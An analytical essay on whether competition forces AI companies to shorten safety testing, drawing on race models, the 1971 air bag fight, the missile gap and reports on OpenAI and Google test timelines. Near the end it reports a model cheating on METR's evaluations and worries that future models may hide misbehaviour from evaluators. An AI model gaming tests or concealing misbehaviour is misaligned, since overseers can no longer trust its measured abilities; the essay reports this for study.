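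Now suppose that a company that releases first will keep 80 per cent of the market. If one company releases while its rival tests, it can expect 0.44 and the rival can expect 0.16. Each company therefore does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so both skip it and can expect 0.3 each, instead of the 0.4 each could expect if both tested.

If the first company keeps only 70 per cent of the market, releasing alone is worth 0.36, so a company that expects its rival to test will test as well. But if it expects its rival to release, waiting is worth only 0.24, so it will release too. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out, in which each company skips the test only because it expects the other to skip it.

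Competition can also make companies too cautious for their own good. Suppose no useful test exists, the chance of an unsafe product is 25 per cent, and the first company to release keeps only 60 per cent of the market. A company that releases alone would lose 0.05 on average, while one that waits for its rival to release would learn whether the product is safe without taking the risk itself. Neither company wants to go first, although each would gain 0.125 on average if both released immediately.

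More generally, Choi and colleagues find that companies shift from a race to the bottom to this kind of waiting as their products become more likely to be unsafe. When the risk is high enough, companies hold back whether they compete or coordinate. A race to the bottom is more likely when the first company to release keeps more of the market and when the products are more alike. A company that blames a rival for a shortened test should therefore be able to say how many customers it would permanently lose by releasing second.

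### How much of the hurry comes from the rival

A company may hurry to beat its rivals, because it is impatient, or because other people would bear most of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure each of these reasons separately. In the model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on shortening the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and a company that gets through the period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

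When the companies race, they take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. Gan also calculates what happens if he removes only one cause of the race:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 75% |
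| Racing, but each company counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each company already counts all the danger that its research adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent. The contest and the failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be removed, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. That share falls to 44 per cent if Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent.

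He also calculates how much an extra month must reduce the danger before a company will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the month must cut the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company requires a cut of 8.3 points. Of that, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest.

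These numbers depend on an assumption, so they support companies that blame competition less strongly than they appear to. Gan does not observe what share of their computing power companies devote to racing. He assumes it is half and sets the intensity of competition in his model to produce that result. Any racing not explained by impatience or by harm the companies don't bear is therefore attributed to competition. Gan acknowledges this and calls the numbers illustrative. Several of them come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also excludes customer revenue during the race from the companies' payoffs.

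The decomposition still helps in judging a company's claim that competition forces it to hurry. The hurry may come partly from the company's freedom to ignore harm to others. Making it pay for that harm would slow it down even if its rivals kept going.

In the calculation, restraint by one company helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies slows to 0.06 per cent, the others slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also has a limited effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies race harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent.

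In Gan's main calculation, companies devote more of their computing power to capability research when they have more rivals. The share is 11 per cent with two companies and 50 per cent with three, and with four it is everything not reserved for safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a related result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to Gan, they find that an industry divided among more companies puts more of its resources into speed. They assume that the industry's total resources are fixed, whereas in Gan's model each new company brings its own computing power.

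### Competition that raises safety

The companies in these races gain customers by being fast, but in many markets they can also gain them by being reliable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can reduce such accidents by paying for extra safety training.

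Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's total profits. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its competitors. Taking those customers raises its own profits but not the industry's total. For five businesses whose services are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), his formulas imply that a small cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to a competing business as to a coordinated industry.

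The developer's incentives are weaker. Its safety training helps every agency, but the developer recovers only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little. Fiercer competition can also reduce total spending on safety because it leaves the agencies with less profit to invest.

Competition has this good effect because the business that could have prevented an accident bears most of the loss. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, which largely harm other people, so his result does not show that rivals make a frontier developer test more carefully for risks such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. But the result does make competition a poor excuse for neglecting faults that customers notice and punish, such as an assistant deleting their files.

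### People and language models in a simulated race

All of these models assume that companies work out their best move and make it. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simplified two-player race. In every round, each player secretly chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5 and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied.

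A winner who had played Unsafe risked losing everything. The chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment, for a winner who had played Unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had done so in half the rounds. Players who finished behind did not face this risk.

In a nine-round race with the 90 per cent risk, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect only 6.8 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe would win the whole prize, with a one-in-ten chance of losing it, and can expect about 99. In the treatment with the 10 per cent risk, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61.2 each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe, so they have little reason to want a common rule.

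Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared the results with a simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population, and with seven language models playing the same game. The simulation predicts that players choose Unsafe 99 per cent of the time under the lowest risk, 98 per cent under the middle one and 2 per cent under the highest. People did not switch so abruptly, and Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the middle and highest risk levels.

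Across all treatments, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The best predictor of a player's choice was what their opponent had done in the previous round. This is some evidence that people cut safety because a rival has just done so, even when the danger should matter more. But the analysis was exploratory, and the players could not make an agreement or ask for a rule.

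The language models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came closest to the human average, but its choices did not depend strongly on its opponent's last move or on anything else that Pham and colleagues measured.

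Language models also may not understand such a game. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it gave the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same game differently. Simulations with language models are therefore weak evidence about what companies would do.

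### From a model to a company

The models are enough to reject the claim that competition always forces companies to cut safety. Whether it does depends on the size of the lead, how much the precautions slow development, how much danger the rival is willing to accept, and how many customers the rival could keep by coming first. A company that claims to have no choice should have estimates of these quantities. Without them, it may still be right, but it has not shown that competition forces its decision.

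No model can supply the estimates for a particular company. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a lead, but they cannot observe how much a rival minds losing (its enmity), and different assumptions about enmity can explain the same behaviour. A leader that is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5 could be responding correctly to a rival with an enmity of 0.6. It could also be cutting safety to save money while facing a rival with an enmity of 0.2, which would never have overtaken it. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that the only drawback of precautions is lost speed.

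A change in the lead is more informative. If the rival's enmity is 0.6, the leader should raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.75 when its lead grows from 0.3 to 0.45, and to 1 when its lead reaches 0.6. The removal test relies on the same pattern, but the formula also implies that a company can do more as its lead grows, while its rival is still competing. If a company knows its lead has doubled but doesn't lengthen its tests, that rival probably wasn't the reason they were short.

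## Two older claims that can now be checked: the air bag in 1971 and the missile gap

Outsiders can rarely compare what leaders say about a rival in public with what they know and say in private. Two American disputes are exceptions because the records are now open. In 1971 the Ford Motor Company asked President Richard Nixon for relief from car safety rules, citing competition from Japan. A decade earlier, American officials had argued over whether the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.

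### What Ford told the president

In 1971 the US Department of Transportation wanted every new car to have a passive restraint, a device such as an air bag that protects people in a crash without their having to do anything. According to *Nixon & Detroit* (2002), a collection of White House records from the television documentary programme Frontline, the rule would apply to cars built after 15 August 1973 and require them to protect occupants from injury in a head-on crash at 30 miles per hour. The carmakers had until 3 May 1971 to challenge the rule in court.

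On 27 April Henry Ford II, the company's chairman, and Lee Iacocca, its president, met Nixon and his aide John Ehrlichman in the Oval Office for 35 minutes. Nixon secretly recorded the meeting. Archivists later transcribed the tape because of a court order in a lawsuit against General Motors, according to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*. The visitors were lobbying, so the tape is better evidence of what they wanted Nixon to believe than of what they believed. But Nixon had promised to keep the conversation confidential and called his own views "extremely pro-business", so they had less need than usual to disguise their reasons.

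Iacocca did most of the talking in the transcript, which is part of Frontline's *rollover*. He said foreign cars had 15 per cent of the American market and about 27 per cent in California. Ford's cheapest car, the Pinto, sold for $1,919, and the Japanese were undercutting it by about $100. Safety equipment already added $150 to the price of a car, and he expected the air bag to raise that to about $400. With inflation and pollution controls as well, the Pinto would cost close to $3,000 by 1975, and he said that at that price "the ballgame's over".

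Iacocca's claim would come close to passing the evidence test, because he named his rivals and gave figures for their prices and sales. But the figures described a market in which no car yet had to have an air bag, so they could not show how much harm requiring one would do.

### Japanese cars had to meet the same rule

Henry Ford himself raised the main difficulty with the argument when he told Nixon that foreign manufacturers "have got to do the same thing", though he added that they paid half the wages. Iacocca claimed a wider gap, saying the Japanese would install whatever American law demanded at $1.50 an hour, while Ford's labour costs had just passed $7 an hour.

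The wage gap gave Ford a real disadvantage, but a smaller one than the full cost of the air bag, which by Iacocca's figures was $250 a car. If half of that was labour, Ford would pay $125 for the work, and a Japanese company that needed the same number of hours would pay about $63 at half the wage, or $27 at $1.50 an hour. The rule would then put Ford about $60 to $100 further behind on each car, compared with $250 if Japanese cars had been exempt.

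Another $60 to $100 per car would have hurt Ford, whose rivals already charged $100 less. But lower wages also made Japanese engines and seats cheaper, and nobody treated that as a reason to leave them out. Ford had got around the wage difference by making the Pinto's engines, transmissions and axles overseas.

Later records confirm that foreign companies were not exempt from the rule. Their American trade group, Automobile Importers of America, took part in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation*, a 1982 appeals court case about the same standard. According to the Justice Department's brief in *Geier v. American Honda*, a case against the American subsidiary of a Japanese manufacturer, the requirement covered all new passenger cars when it finally took effect.

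Ford fought a government rule that also covered its rivals, so its claim fails the common-rule test. The wage gap did give Ford a better excuse than a company has when its rivals' costs are the same. But all four American carmakers involved were competing with the same Japanese cars, and White House aide George Crawford reported that General Motors and Chrysler had agreed to the rule despite some objections, while Ford and American Motors objected strenuously.

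Most of Iacocca's other objections did not depend on Japanese competition. Ford had finished designing its 1973 models and nearly finished its 1974 models, so late changes would waste money it had already spent. The company was testing air bags but had removed an explosive charge because nobody at Ford would volunteer to drive with one. Customers sent thousands of letters about repairs and none about safety. Higher prices might also lead people to stop buying cars altogether.

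The Transportation Department agreed that air bags would be expensive. It expected them to cost $100 a car at first and $150 to $200 by 1975, or $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year for the country by 1976. In the tenth year, when nearly every car on the road would have them, it expected them to save 5,500 lives and prevent 200,000 disabling injuries. Ford and the department disagreed about the price, but at either price a carmaker could honestly have opposed the rule because it thought air bags weren't worth the money. That is a different argument from saying that competition from Japan had made them unaffordable.

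### Why the White House suspended the rule

Three days after the meeting, Ehrlichman called John Volpe, the secretary of transportation, and told him to suspend the rule. In Frontline's *Conversation with Sec. Volpe*, Ehrlichman gives the president's two "controlling considerations" without mentioning Japan. The carmakers had persuaded Nixon that the air bag was a bad idea, and they were "basically our friends".

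Nixon had told Ford and Iacocca that the matter involved America's competitive position and had asked them to brief his economic adviser on the Japanese. Competition may therefore have influenced him, and a phone call to a cabinet member who disagreed with the decision does not fully explain his motives. But political advantage clearly played a part. In May Ehrlichman asked another aide, Charles Colson, to make sure the manufacturers knew that the president had personally ordered the change. According to a New York Times report that Frontline cites, Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon wanted Colson to ask Ford for a political contribution.

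Volpe protested that Ed Cole of General Motors had told him the company could meet the rule if it had a choice of methods and until 1973 to comply. Ehrlichman answered that General Motors had objected more recently. He may have been right, since the company's chairman, James Roche, also went to see Nixon about the air bag. General Motors' acceptance is therefore weaker evidence against Ford than it appears from Crawford's memo alone.

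By September the White House had negotiated a new deadline, and Volpe wanted passive restraints in 1976 models. Henry Ford and executives at General Motors and Chrysler told Nixon's aide Peter Flanigan that this was entirely acceptable, but that for political purposes they would say publicly that they would have preferred a later date. The deal suggests that time mattered more to them than Japanese competition, since Japanese wages were unlikely to catch up with American ones in two or three years. It also shows that a company's public complaint about a rule may reveal little about whether the company can accept the rule.

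### What the carmakers did with the extra time

The new deadline did not hold either. In the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion on the air bag, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co*, White (1983) counted about 60 notices in which the department imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed the requirement. For cars built from August 1973, manufacturers could instead install seat belts with an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people had buckled up. Most planned to do so, but drivers hated the interlocks, and Congress banned mandatory interlocks in 1974. Two years later Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive-restraint requirement. He found the devices technologically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist them.

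His successor, Brock Adams, brought the requirement back in 1977, to take effect first for large cars in the 1982 model year. In February 1981 a new secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the question because the car industry was struggling, and later that year the department repealed the requirement. Iacocca had been right that the industry was heading for trouble, but the passive restraint requirement cannot have caused that trouble, because it had never taken effect.

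The delays also make his argument about lead time look weaker, because a company that needs more time should use it when it gets it. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to put air bags in almost none of their new cars and automatic seat belts in about 99 per cent, and most owners would be able to detach the belts and leave them that way. One innocent explanation is that a company has little reason to invest in a device when the government keeps changing its mind about requiring it. Still, between 1975 and 1980 Volkswagen sold about 350,000 of its small Rabbits with automatic belts, according to a note in the opinion as reproduced by FindLaw. General Motors sold 21,000 Chevettes with them. A foreign rival had therefore sold a passive restraint, though not an air bag, on a small car long before anyone forced it to.

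The department defended the repeal by arguing that people would detach the belts, so the requirement might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion. In June 1983 all nine justices agreed that this justification was inadequate, because the department had never considered requiring air bags alone. Its lawyers and the carmakers offered further reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting air bags in small cars. The justices refused to consider these reasons because the department had not relied on them when it made its decision.

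White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag for nearly a decade. The Transportation Department issued a new rule in 1984 and phased it in over four years from September 1986, according to another Justice Department brief. The phase-in began fifteen years after the Oval Office meeting. In 1977 the government had estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

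The comparison with AI has a serious limitation. American law could bind Toyota because Toyota wanted to sell cars in the United States. An American law could also set conditions for any Chinese model sold there, but it could not control what a Chinese company trained at home or what the Chinese government did with it. A competitive claim about sales in one country is therefore easier to answer with a common rule than a claim about military power.

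### A gap in missiles that nobody had counted

No American law could limit Soviet missiles, so the truth of claims about them depended on how many there were. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soon afterwards it launched the first two artificial satellites. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), traces the controversy to a December 1957 estimate in which American intelligence agencies suggested that the Soviet programme might be on a "crash" basis.

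In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. That year US Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. The following February the agencies issued a forecast of how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have ready. The Air Force thought the later figures too low and added its own. Analysts worked out the actual numbers later in the 1960s:

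| | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' forecast of Soviet intercontinental missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. They had based the low end of their range on what one factory could produce and the high end on what two could. They had not identified any Soviet launch sites when they issued the forecast.

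US intelligence agencies had a record of Soviet test flights. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but by late August 1959 the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies dropped the idea that it was a crash effort. They still assumed that a country that kept testing a missile meant to deploy it in large numbers.

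Better evidence arrived after mid-1960. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credit the U-2 spy plane and especially the new Corona satellites, which photographed Soviet territory from orbit. Parkinson and Potter also credit secret agents and intercepted communications. In September 1961 the CIA's acting director, General Cabell, told the White House that the current estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). Later that month the intelligence agencies lowered it to between 10 and 25 (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

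Even this was more than the Soviets had, but the agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Nor did they lower every estimate, since the new evidence confirmed their belief that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. One would expect these mixed results if the analysts were following the evidence instead of looking for reassurance.

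### Who believed in the gap

The CIA's analysts were probably sincere. They gave up the theory of a crash Soviet missile program in 1959, before they had the satellite photographs, and their director, Allen Dulles, defended the lower forecast at a hostile Senate hearing in January 1960, although the higher one would have pleased the senators. Lyndon Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, wanted to know why the Republican administration had changed how it measured the threat. Thomas Gates, the new defense secretary, had said there was no gap, and his explanation was that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Dulles insisted that the analysts also had more evidence.

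The analysts were less careful about Khrushchev's boast. In a June 1959 paper, the CIA accepted as fact that Soviet mass production had begun, although Khrushchev had an obvious reason to exaggerate. A rival's boasts about its strength deserve as much caution as the unchecked reports that the corn-syrup maker Staley relied on. Bird and Bird note that the agencies had also recently believed in a large Soviet bomber force that did not exist.

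McElroy's claim is harder to call false, because he said only that the Soviets could gain such a lead. Cabell believed that they had been able to deploy many more ICBMs but chose to build only a few, because their first model was too cumbersome, and concentrated on developing a better one. A rival may be able to move much faster than it wants to, so a government that cites a rival's capability to justify its own haste should also explain why the rival would use it.

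The Air Force could use the higher numbers to argue for more missiles and bombers, and Democrats could use them against the administration in an election year. Khrushchev also gained, because the supposed gap made Soviet threats more frightening. Bird and Bird say that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. They also say that corporate interests were among those that made the true number harder to find.

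The Air Force's interest in a high figure does not prove that it was insincere. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) reports that the 1960 estimates of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 ranged from the Army and Navy's 50 to the Air Force's 200. The Army and Navy had a motive to give a low figure, because they competed with the Air Force for money, and their figure was the closest to the truth. The Air Force also believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and would build whatever it took. After the new evidence arrived, it lowered its figure for mid-1961 to about 50, still at least twice the other agencies' figures. The agencies thought they had good coverage of just over half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, so the Air Force could still suppose that the rest were hidden.

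Most of these people made an honest mistake, and some had reasons to be slow to correct it. The CIA was a party to the dispute, so its historians may be too generous to its analysts, but the record of falling estimates supports their account. The public could not check any of this at the time because Dulles used secret evidence in his testimony, and the CIA did not release Parkinson and Potter's history until 2011.

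An AI lead would be harder to check this way, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the model inside it can do or which tests its developer skipped. Inspectors would need access to the models and to the people who train them, which a foreign rival is unlikely to grant. They would also have to work much faster. Four years passed between the Soviet missile test and the revised count, while Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months.

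Another difference is that American officials used the missile gap to argue for building more weapons, whereas competitive claims in AI are used to argue for doing without a precaution. The photographs could show that the Soviet Union was not ahead. But if they had shown 200 launchers, the government would still have had to decide which risks were worth taking to catch up.

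## Shortened safety testing at OpenAI and Google

No one has yet made the AI companies' internal files public, whereas a court order released the tape of Ford's meeting with Nixon. Information about the length of safety tests at OpenAI and Google comes from unnamed staff who talked to reporters, from outside evaluators, and from the companies' reports on their own models. These sources are fairly good evidence of how long the tests took, but poor evidence of the reasons for that length.

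Testers, reporters and lawyers suing OpenAI say that competition shortened its safety tests. OpenAI seldom blames a rival and usually answers that the tests were long enough. It can't be using competition as a pretext when it denies that competition made the difference. But its denials also need checking, because saying it had cut tests to beat a rival would help the people suing it.

### Six months for GPT-4 and one week for GPT-4o

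OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report of April 2025. Testers found some of the model's dangers only after two months of testing, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), which covers the same report.

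Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT around the end of 2022 (Fortune, 2025), so OpenAI did much of its GPT-4 testing before its largest rival was racing to catch up. GPT-4 is therefore the closest known case of OpenAI testing a model without pressure from a rival, and the company took its time. But OpenAI also had a much smaller business then and less experience testing such models, and either difference could help explain why later tests were shorter.

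OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed these evaluations into one week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

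A member of the testing team said a week had been enough, though he agreed it was tight. His team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities. In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

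GPT-4o received testing beyond that single week. Red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, had worked on successive versions since early March, about ten weeks before the launch. This comes from OpenAI's own report on the model, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked. Because the one week and the ten weeks measure different things, a comparison with GPT-4's six months needs to specify which is being used.

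Lawsuits described in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* allege that Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May and ordered OpenAI to launch GPT-4o a day earlier. If this is true, spending three weeks on the evaluations instead of one would have delayed the launch to 27 May, 13 days after Google's presentation. OpenAI would have lost some publicity and perhaps some customers. This would have been more than a setback only if many of those customers had stayed with Google for good, as they do in the model by Choi and colleagues.

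The fallback plan also weakens the argument that Google left OpenAI no choice, because OpenAI could have launched the earlier version on 13 May and spent longer testing the newer one. Its leaders were apparently willing to change the model but not the date. Google's event could explain this, but so could plans the company had already made around that date. None of the staff the Post quoted blamed a rival.

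### Less than a week for some testers of o3

By April 2025 the complaint had spread to other models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released that month, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Its sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The Decoder's summary does not tie the haste to any particular launch by those companies, so the testing time cannot be compared with OpenAI's lead.

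Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* quotes a tester from the same report who gave a different reason: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Rivals would be a constraint here only if customers would have switched to them instead of waiting, and the remark doesn't show whether they would have.

Other testers had longer. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, worked on o3 and a smaller model for three weeks, although OpenAI's report on the models gives 15 days. METR warned that more thorough testing would probably reveal further abilities or risks. It had also received an earlier version of o3, which OpenAI called "basically identical" to the one it released.

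Evaluators can start testing an earlier version while the company is still finishing the model, so ten days of testing might delay the release by only two. But evaluators can then miss a danger that appears in the last stage of training.

The Financial Times also raised a problem less related to speed. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune some models for misuse, giving them extra training in, for example, biology, to see how dangerous they could become. The newspaper reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no common standard requires such tests and that it documents what it does. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the company made the promise and then left out its newest models.

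### Safety reports that came late or not at all

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool on 2 February 2025 before publishing the safety report, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful new models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). In the same week as the GPT-4.1 release, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety policy, which a later section covers.

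Google was also late with a safety report. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring and published the report weeks later, as Swan notes in a piece that is mostly opinion.

It is hard to blame a missing safety report on competition, because publishing finished results takes little time. If Google had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, publishing a short report on the same day would barely have delayed the release. If it had not finished, releasing the model was a more serious problem than the late report. A missing report does not prove that a company skipped the tests. The company might consider an early release an experiment and save the report for the final version, although people can misuse experimental models too.

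The case against Google rests on publication dates, with no inside accounts like those about OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that pressure to outpace rivals can lead to reckless decisions, Axios reported. He was describing the industry in general and did not say Google had made such a decision about Gemini.

### The code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

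The memo is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed Google was a threat. Altman wrote it for his own employees, and he was willing to delay advertising revenue to respond, which would pass the consistency test. But the press accounts of the memo describe which projects should come first and don't mention shortening safety tests. They also show that OpenAI could move people and computing power quickly when its leaders thought something was urgent. It could have moved some to safety testing to finish sooner without testing less.

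Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the memo had set the release date. She told reporters that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives added that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo.

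This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in ten days, but it doesn't show when the company had planned to release it. Those customers, including a legal software company and a note-taking app, were testing whether the model was useful, which is different from looking for dangers. According to Garner's *When Speed Beats Perfection*, some employees reportedly wanted more time but lost the argument. This claim is second-hand, and the employees may have wanted a better product rather than a safer one. A release schedule from November would show whether the code red changed the date.

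### Whether faster tests are weaker tests

OpenAI's main defence of shorter tests is that it has automated much of the work. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in 2025 that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The outside evaluators' time with OpenAI's models has gone up and down since 2024, according to miclchen:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
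|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

SecureBio tests for biological risks, so its eight days are not directly comparable with METR's three weeks. The same list has only one entry for Google, an unspecified "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024.

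The European Union's code of practice for AI developers recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of this kind. Giving METR that long with GPT-4.5 would have added about three weeks. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's estimate, so OpenAI might or might not have lost its place by waiting three more weeks. It would almost certainly have lost its place if it had spent six months testing every model, as it did with GPT-4, unless the tests ran alongside training. Competition can therefore be a real reason not to test for six months without excusing a test period of only one week.

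Short tests are also common outside OpenAI and Google. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in February 2026. One would expect short tests across companies if competition were pressuring all of them, but also if none of them liked to wait.

Automation saves time on work that can be split into many separate attempts. For GPT-5.6, which appeared in mid-2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any request. The search would take about a month with 1,000 such chips, and with 10,000 it would take about three days and be just as thorough.

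Adding more chips does less to speed up the design of new experiments. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed significant time to develop the experiments. A short test also provides little evidence that a model lacks the abilities the test fails to find. After its six days with o1-preview, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

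Human experts can also find what a company has missed. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly check the final version before launch.

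Competition is a weak explanation for OpenAI's decision not to wait until the institute could check. Anthropic had kept Mythos, its model with similar hacking abilities, from the public. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model the same week but admitted it was three to six months behind the leaders. OpenAI may still have worried about losing ordinary customers to Anthropic or Google. The obstacle to the institute's check may also have been technical, in which case a few more days would have helped only if someone had used the time to fix the problem.

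More time does not solve every problem with testing. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with unusually good access, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tries to measure how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, for a model to complete it half the time. But the model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of these figures reliable. METR also worried that future models might learn to hide their misbehaviour, which evaluators could rule out only with deep access to the company's internal systems.

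OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

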